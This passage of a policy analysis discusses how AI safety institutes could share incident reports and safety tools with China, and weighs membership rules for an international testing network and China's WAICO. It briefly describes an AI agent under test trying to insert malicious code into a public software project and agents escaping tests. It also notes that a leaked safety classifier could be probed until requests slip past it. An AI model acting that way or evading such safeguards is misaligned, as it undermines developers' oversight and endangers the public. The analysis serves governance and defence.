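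The CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, treat an incident as more serious if illegal information spreads widely after a hack. A Chinese draft might treat AI incidents the same way. If the British side accepted that wording, it would be agreeing that political speech can be a safety incident.

The definition should cover two kinds of event that could affect another country: an AI system takes actions its operators did not permit on computers or equipment, or it contributes to serious physical or technical damage. Text alone would count only if it led to such damage. A broader definition, covering any AI system that acts outside the limits its operators set, is neutrally worded but would include a chatbot that criticised the Party, because Chinese operators must set political limits.

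Trying the definition on real and imaginary events is a good way to find its gaps.

| Event | Would it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent under test tries to slip malicious code into a public software project, as in UK AISI's July 2026 accident | Yes | It acted without permission, even if nobody suffered damage |
| Criminals use an open model to shut down a foreign hospital's computers | Yes | It contributed to serious damage, although the model did what its users asked |
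| A chatbot calls for Taiwan's independence | No | It produced only text, and no damage followed |
| Thieves copy an unreleased model from a company | No | The AI system did nothing, though the theft could be very dangerous |

The stolen model is the hardest of these cases. Other governments would want to know about the theft, but Thurnherr would not share detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies even within the Network, because the reports could reveal weaknesses to other thieves. The partners could leave thefts out of the first version and let each government decide whether to warn others.

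They also need to agree on what a first report should contain. It could state when the incident began, what kind of system was involved, which networks it affected, what others should block, and whom to call. It should leave out model weights, test methods and undisclosed software flaws. Chinese law would in any case prevent the Chinese side from sharing most undisclosed flaws with foreigners.

UK AISI should accept the request, provided that both sides publish the same definition in English and Chinese and keep political content out of it. The agreement would not oblige anyone to report, so a government embarrassed by an accident could still keep quiet. But it would find it harder to claim later that it had not known the event was serious.

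### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

This kind of agreement between adversaries has a precedent. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed and harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It covered how their navies behaved at sea and did not limit the size or purpose of their fleets. Crews would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Ships would use agreed signals to explain what they were doing. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval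 attachés would exchange information after a collision, and officers would meet every year to review the agreement.

American naval officers counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s probably contributed to the fall, but the annual meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Graylin considers the precedent important because the two countries made the agreement expecting to remain adversaries.

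The comparison supports a narrow agreement that specialists write and review regularly, but it fails in three respects. Both crews in a near-collision know that it happened, whereas an AI agent can escape from a test in a private data centre without anyone abroad noticing. An AI safety institute also cannot order a company to report an accident, as a navy can order its captains. Finally, the superpowers had similar fleets and had frightened each other in similar ways, while American and Chinese officials do not yet agree on which AI failures should frighten them.

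The record between the United States and China is also less encouraging. In 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters between their ships, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. But the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Commanders who want to drive the other side away have little reason to follow rules that make encounters safer. An AI agreement has a better chance if it covers something both governments want to prevent, such as an AI agent that neither of them controls.

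### Second case: a classifier for harmful text

Suppose the Shanghai AI Laboratory asks Canada's institute for a classifier that flags requests for help making chemical weapons, saying it wants to protect users of its own models. The aim is good, and chemical weapons are among the few harms that every government in the discussion says it wants to prevent. China has been a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997.

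The request covers a written description of what to flag, the trained classifier, the labelled examples used to train it, and knowledge of how to reduce its mistakes. The last may be the most valuable. If a service receives a million messages, ten of them dangerous, a classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand will produce about 1,000 false alarms, or more than 110 for each dangerous message it catches. Staff who have to read all of them will soon stop reading carefully.

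Thurnherr's questions already rule out sharing much of the package. The labelled examples may contain dangerous chemistry, and an attacker with a leaked copy of the classifier could rephrase a request in private until it got through. The Canadian institute would have good reason to withhold both from most foreign partners, including some in the Network.

Withholding the Canadian model would do little to prevent censorship, because anyone can already download a classifier that applies whatever rules the user writes, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. Methods for catching disguised requests are more sensitive. Chinese internet users have long avoided censors by replacing banned words with others that sound similar, and a method that recognises disguised questions about chemistry could be good at recognising disguised political speech too. Fewer false alarms would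 also help a censor search more messages with the same staff.

An institute cannot assume that a transfer is acceptable just because no law forbids it, since export rules might not cover the technology involved. The EU, for example, can require a licence for surveillance technology that may contribute to repression, but only if the product is specially designed for covert surveillance. A chemical-weapons classifier would probably fall outside that rule.

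The Canadian institute should refuse to send the classifier, the examples or the techniques for catching disguised requests. The partners could still write a common description of the harm, based on the convention's public lists of chemicals, and agree on how to report missed dangers and false alarms. Each could then run its own classifier on the same harmless stand-in questions and publish the results.

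The laboratory could also send its classifier to the Canadian testers, who would run it on their confidential examples and return only its overall score. The laboratory would learn whether its safeguard worked without receiving the dangerous material. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure test environments that keep such examples private. The partners would have to limit the number of attempts, because a developer that gets a new score after every small change can gradually work out what the hidden examples contain.

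If the CAC made the same request, the institute should offer only the published description of the harm. The CAC could still obtain any report that the Shanghai laboratory received, so treating the two differently would not keep information from the CAC. But the Canadians would avoid testing and improving a censor's filtering software.

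## Deciding who may join the Network, and what exclusion has led to

An institute can decide case by case what to send to a laboratory in Shanghai. The Network has to decide earlier, when it chooses its members, because they hear most of the discussion of drafts and problems before anyone has sorted out what outsiders may see.

### Admission without a written rule

Just before the Network's first meeting in November 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) found in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it had no formal procedure for admitting members or making any other decisions. They saw it more as a gathering of different bodies than as a body in its own right. It had no secretariat, so the British and American institutes did most of the organising.

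There is still no public rule for admitting countries to the Network. The UK government announced a new name and a coordinator for it in December 2025 but did not explain how another country could join. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) and the guidance from July 2026 both list the ten members but give no admission rule. The members may have agreed on one in private.

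Unless the members have changed how they make decisions, the Network probably still works as CSIS described it in 2024, as a group of equals who decide by consensus or opt in to the projects they like. Under consensus, a single member can block an applicant. NIST writes that CAISI takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence", so the United States would very likely block China even if the other nine members wanted to admit it.

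Germany is an easier case because it now has an institute and no member has an obvious reason to object to its joining. If the members admit Germany and explain why, India and others will at least have a precedent to cite.

### Four possible rules

The governments concerned don't restrict membership to democracies elsewhere, although such a rule would be the easiest to defend in a parliament and would spare members from lending their reputation to governments that censor. The Global Partnership on AI, which the G7 launched with a commitment to human rights and democratic values, has admitted Saudi Arabia, according to Digital Watch's *Saudi Arabia steps into global AI leadership to shape AI future*. The Saudi Data and AI Authority led the accession. Pax Silica, Washington's coalition on AI supply chains, includes the UAE, Qatar and Kazakhstan, according to The Asset's *Five Asean countries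 join China-led AI group*.

Requiring a national institute, though it sounds more neutral, can reward countries for little more than a name and a website. China, for example, set up CnAISDA within months and with no known staff. The rule could also waste money, since small countries might each found an institute just to join. Adan and colleagues mention regional institutes as a way to avoid this.

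CSIS preferred to judge applicants by what they could do, and suggested that they show a minimum of expertise and capacity before joining. Whether a country qualifies would then depend on the task. Kenya probably cannot test a frontier model for hacking skills, but its reviewers can judge an answer in Kiswahili. The UAE could do the same for Arabic, which was not among the ten languages in Singapore's multilingual exercise.

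The last possible criterion is security, meaning whether a member can keep confidential material from thieves and from other parts of its own government. Adan and colleagues wanted strong cybersecurity from any country with full access. They thought methods for testing national-security risks might be best shared only among institutes that already exchange intelligence and have secure facilities. A security rule can change behaviour when the reward is large enough. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Such a rule would be harder for China to meet, because its intelligence law applies to every Chinese laboratory.

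The table applies the four rules to the ten members and three outsiders. Under the first rule, a state passes if both V-Dem and EIU class it as a democracy. The contribution column shows whether a state could help with a joint test like those Singapore has led. The security ratings are the roughest, because governments rarely publish how well they guard each other's secrets. These ratings are based mostly on existing intelligence and defence ties.

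| State | Democracy | National institute | Contribution | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | In | In | In | In |
| Canada | In | In | In | In |
| European Union | Probably in, though not rated as a bloc | In | In | Probably in |
| France | In | In | In | Probably in |
| Japan | In | In | In | Probably in |
| Kenya | Depends on the index | Out | In, for Kiswahili | Unclear |
| Singapore | Depends on the index | In | In | Probably in |
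| South Korea | In | In | In | Probably in |
| United Kingdom | In | In | In | In |
| United States | In | In | In | In |
| China | Out | Unclear, since CnAISDA tests nothing itself | In, for tests of open models | Out |
| India | Depends on the index | In on paper | Possibly, for Indian languages | Unclear |
| United Arab Emirates | Out | Out | Possibly, for Arabic | Unclear |

None of the four rules would produce the Network's present membership. The democracy rule would exclude Kenya or Singapore, depending on the index used, and the institute rule would exclude Kenya. A contribution rule would keep all ten members but also admit China. A security rule would exclude China and probably keep nine of the ten members, but Kenya's place would be uncertain.

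India's absence from the Network is the hardest to justify. India does at least as well as Kenya on three of the four rules, and its contribution is uncertain mainly because no joint test has included it. The UAE has a weaker case for membership because it has no public testing body separate from its developers.

It makes the most sense to choose who works on a project by what they can contribute, and to limit what each participant sees on security grounds. China could then help with some tests without getting access to the confidential material. Chinese officials could understand and argue with a security reason for withholding it, whereas they can do nothing about a rule that excludes their system of government.

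### The proposal for three tiers

Adan and colleagues worked out a version of this in 2024. They borrowed the idea of tiers from bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

| Tier | Who qualifies | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent | Vote, lead working groups and use everything the members share |
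| Associate member | Countries whose governments have only begun to work on AI safety | Join working groups, use some shared material and follow decisions without a vote |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | Join particular projects and give expert advice |

Core members would also have to help run the group, for instance by hosting meetings. A small secretariat would have permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three seats that rotate among the other core members.

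Under this plan, associate status could also suit a country that does serious safety work but that core members hesitate to work with closely, because of weak cybersecurity or for geopolitical reasons. The Chinese state could join on these terms. Members could then work with it where their interests overlapped, without having to deal with it on subjects such as human rights. Britain did something similar at Bletchley Park, where Chinese officials attended only some of the meetings.

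The other option was to leave the Chinese government out and invite particular institutions or scientists as observers. The individual candidates included Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan. The institutions included the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had hinted at inviting Chinese scientists to San Francisco.

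CnAISDA did not exist when Adan and colleagues wrote. It could now take an associate seat, but since it does no testing, it might send senior professors and officials to meetings where the others sent engineers. Observer seats would bring in testers directly, but they would also let the Network choose China's representatives, which Beijing may resent, and the people invited would probably still need permission to come. Admitting CAICT as an observer would be close to admitting the ministry it belongs to. Observer seats for the Shanghai laboratory's testers fit the Network's technical work better than an associate seat for CnAISDA.

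China might refuse both, since a seat without a vote in a group founded by the United States may not appeal to a country with leading AI developers. Adan and colleagues warned that formal ranks could disappoint the states that received them, and this applies to existing members too. Kenya is now an equal member of the Network but would probably become an associate under their criteria. The Network would have to explain that change to Kenya, perhaps in the same month that it invited China.

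### Projects with an end date

The proposal's plan for working groups is less awkward. Some groups would be permanent and follow subjects such as AI incidents. Others would exist for one project, such as building a particular evaluation, and then close. Adan and colleagues thought the temporary groups especially suitable for Chinese research institutions and AI companies. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project, and the members would know more about whether to invite the same people again.

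In the joint exercises that Singapore led, members of the Network could take part or stay out without any change in their status. Adding an outside laboratory to such an exercise would be a smaller step than admitting a state to the Network.

The third exercise, on agents, would have been a good candidate. Its tasks were already public, and the Shanghai laboratory's staff could have checked agents' output in Mandarin. The members could have required beforehand that everyone use the same published tasks, that nobody add political items to the scoring, and that the report list each participant's contribution. Even with a time limit, a partner keeps the methods it learns during a six-month project, so the restrictions on sharing have to be the same as for a permanent member.

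CSIS favoured a single threshold for membership. The Network would reach other countries through partnerships with bodies such as the G20 or the Global Partnership on AI. Members that gave more time, money and expertise would eventually get more say, whereas Adan and colleagues would have given every core member a full vote. CSIS expected its approach to put the American and British institutes in charge and encourage others to invest.

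The CSIS threshold is simpler, and it would prevent the group from filling up with members who contribute nothing. But the CSIS advice on new members did not mention China. Taken literally, its competence test would give China a stronger case for joining than several current members have. The tiers at least openly address applicants that are competent but mistrusted.

### The price of staying small

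People share more with partners they trust, and a small group of trusted partners can usually agree faster. CSIS worried that a larger Network would be less nimble, because even friendly countries may lack the expertise to help and still take up everyone's time.

The Network's record only partly supports this. Its members took 20 months from their first meeting to complete a best-practice document, even without a Chinese delegation to slow the work. The most sensitive material also doesn't pass through the Network. Adan and colleagues advised against giving all members access to unreleased models, because some core members might not be safe recipients and companies would want to choose who saw their systems. The British and American institutes have their own arrangements for access to these models.

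China's absence therefore protects fewer secrets than one might expect, but it does make frank conversation easier. A tester may be slower to admit that a method gives unreliable scores if an official from a rival government is present. Excluding China also keeps the United States in the group. If Washington left over China's admission, the Network would gain one frontier state but lose another, the one whose government has the closest ties to most leading developers.

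Network members have little influence over how Chinese companies test some of the world's most widely used open models before release. Chinese testers might use the Network's methods at that stage if they had helped to write them, but this is uncertain because Chinese companies would still follow the CAC's requirements first. They can also adopt the Network's published guidance without China joining.

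A wide group, by contrast, may agree only on what its least ambitious member will accept. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the UAE, backed a declaration at the AI summit in India. The commitments were voluntary, which is partly why so many governments could sign.

However, large groups can do detailed technical work. China and the United States both sit on the international AI standards committee run by ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards. In December 2023 the committee published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations should manage AI systems. It covers management processes and sets no limit on a model's dangerous abilities, so it shows that rivals can write a usable text without settling their hardest disagreements. The work took years, a serious drawback when a guide to testing AI agents may be out of date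 in months.

### Does "measurement" make it easier?

The Network's new name removes one obstacle to wider membership because it no longer implies that every member has a safety institute or defines safety the same way.

National measurement institutes offer a model for deciding who may join. In 1999 the directors of many of these institutes, including the American NIST and China's National Institute of Metrology, signed an arrangement to recognise each other's work. Their laboratories measure the same object or sample, report the result with its margin of error, and publish the comparison. A laboratory's reputation for accurate measurement depends on those comparisons and on reviews by its peers, so the other institutes don't have to approve of its government.

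AI testers could copy the procedure. Each institute would run the same harmless benchmark on the same open model and submit its score before seeing anyone else's. If the scores differed widely, the institutes would recheck their settings and scoring rules. Over time, each institute would build a public record of how well its results matched the others', and a Chinese laboratory could take part without receiving anything confidential.

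The analogy with physical measurement does not hold for dangerous abilities. Two laboratories can compare kilograms without teaching each other anything harmful, but AI safety institutes would have to reveal techniques that attackers want in order to compare how well they draw out a model's hacking skills. Someone also has to choose what to measure, so the disputes over political content would remain.

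The Network's new name has not changed American policy either. NIST made its remark about authoritarian influence in February 2026, two months after the Network dropped "safety" from its name. The new focus gives members a good reason to invite a Chinese laboratory to a project, but they would still have to be willing to do so.

### WAICO

While the Network stayed at ten members, China gathered a much larger group. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

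China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its task is to promote cooperation on AI and the technology's development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The agreement also contains rules on membership and decision-making, two matters that the Network has never publicly settled.

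SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 signatories to WAICO by early August, after eight more had joined. They include Russia, Iran, Belarus and Myanmar, but also Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections. According to SESEC, any state may join. In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that by 9 November the number had reached 38 and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running.

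WAICO had therefore published priorities by then, but no detailed work programme. 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, another Xinhua report, give three:

- helping developing countries build AI skills, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy;
- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source projects;
- supporting the UN's role in governing AI, including its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

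Testing frontier models is not among them. China has made the most concrete offer so far. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China plans to provide them through cooperation centres in groups such as the African Union and BRICS. A government with few AI engineers may find this training more useful than a guide to benchmark settings.

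Neither India nor the UAE appears on SESEC's list, so WAICO is not simply made up of the states the Network left out. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network. Singapore has also been invited to join WAICO, and its digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that it would consider the offer, noting that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no common position. Seven other ASEAN members had signed by August.

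According to 孙 and 周, joining WAICO does not restrict a country's cooperation with others. Kenya's double membership is therefore no reason to push it out of the Network, especially as its Network work on Kiswahili involves little that is secret. If Singapore joined WAICO, the other Network members might reasonably ask which of its officials worked with WAICO and whether they also handled the Network's confidential material. They should ask the same of any member with close ties to a rival group.

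### The UN dialogue

On 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai, governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Graylin and colleagues describe it as the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on the subject. Secretary-General António Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-backed network to help countries build AI capacity.

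More than 1,500 submissions had come in beforehand. Most non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritized building capacity. This suggests that a network open to every state would spend its time on capacity. A government whose hospitals and universities cannot afford computing power has good reason to care more about getting it than about whether a model can find software flaws. The UN is the right place for that discussion, and a group of ten testing bodies would handle it badly.

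### Rival or complement?

WAICO overlaps so much with the UN's plans that observers interpret it in two ways. Graylin sets out the competitive interpretation, in which China built WAICO to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN could agree on anything binding. The absence of the major Western democracies would then be intentional. In the other interpretation, WAICO offers the same kind of training and access to computing that the proposed UN fund would provide, and the two could work together.

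Graylin thinks China intends WAICO to be competitive, but that its actual work is complementary. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status, take part in any technical work on evaluation standards, and try to make WAICO's programmes compatible with the UN fund. This seems better than a boycott, because observers would see draft standards early and staying away would not stop 38 states from adopting them. But Western governments should decline to endorse texts on content control. Chatham House points out that China's calls for AI to stay under "human control" effectively mean control by party bodies such as the CAC.

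Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that Beijing called WAICO a "useful supplement" to the UN. The Carnegie Endowment also expected it to complement China's UN work, but as a place where members would settle on common positions before arguing for them together at the UN. Such a caucus could comply with UN procedures and still compete with the positions that Network members take there.

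WAICO does not currently compete with the Network, because it doesn't test models or write guidance for testers. In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad. That had not happened by July 2026, when CnAISDA was still convening the technical workshop in Shanghai. The prediction could still come true if WAICO adopts a testing standard and its members require it when they buy AI systems. Companies might then face one set of tests from the Network's members and another from WAICO's.

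### How much exclusion explains

The best evidence that exclusion changed Chinese behaviour is CnAISDA, which was created partly in the hope of an invitation to the Network. The evidence from WAICO is much weaker. Li proposed it eight months after the Network's first meeting, which is consistent with a response to exclusion but proves little.

Chinese commentary complains about exclusion. An article from CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's foreign service, called existing efforts "partial and often exclusionary" and presented WAICO as the inclusive alternative. But its examples were the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed, the G7's Hiroshima process, and a UN advisory body whose members included Zeng Yi and other Chinese experts. The passage does not mention the Network. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (经济日报, 2026), a commentary in the official Economic Daily, argues more broadly that developing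 countries have too little representation and that AI governance is too fragmented. A new organisation may improve representation, but it adds to the fragmentation.

The plan's history is also evidence against exclusion from the Network as the main cause. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before the first AI safety institutes existed, and it already supported talks at the UN on an international body for AI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative. He was speaking as a guest at China's ceremony, so his words were partly politeness, but the dates are not in dispute.

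The Network had even less to do with the creation of the UN dialogue. Governments, including Western ones, agreed to hold the dialogue when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, two months before the Network first met. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025.

A Chinese seat in the Network would probably not have prevented WAICO. The Network's ten testing bodies could not have given Beijing a headquarters in Shanghai, a market for its technology or a following among developing countries. Exclusion may have made WAICO more attractive, and it certainly gave Chinese officials a good argument for it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that France brought India, Kenya, South Korea and Brazil into this year's G7 meetings, where AI discussions included sharing information about incidents. Kenya and Brazil also signed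 the WAICO agreement. Neither China nor the West has so far made governments like theirs choose between them, so they can take Chinese training places and also receive Western warnings about AI accidents.
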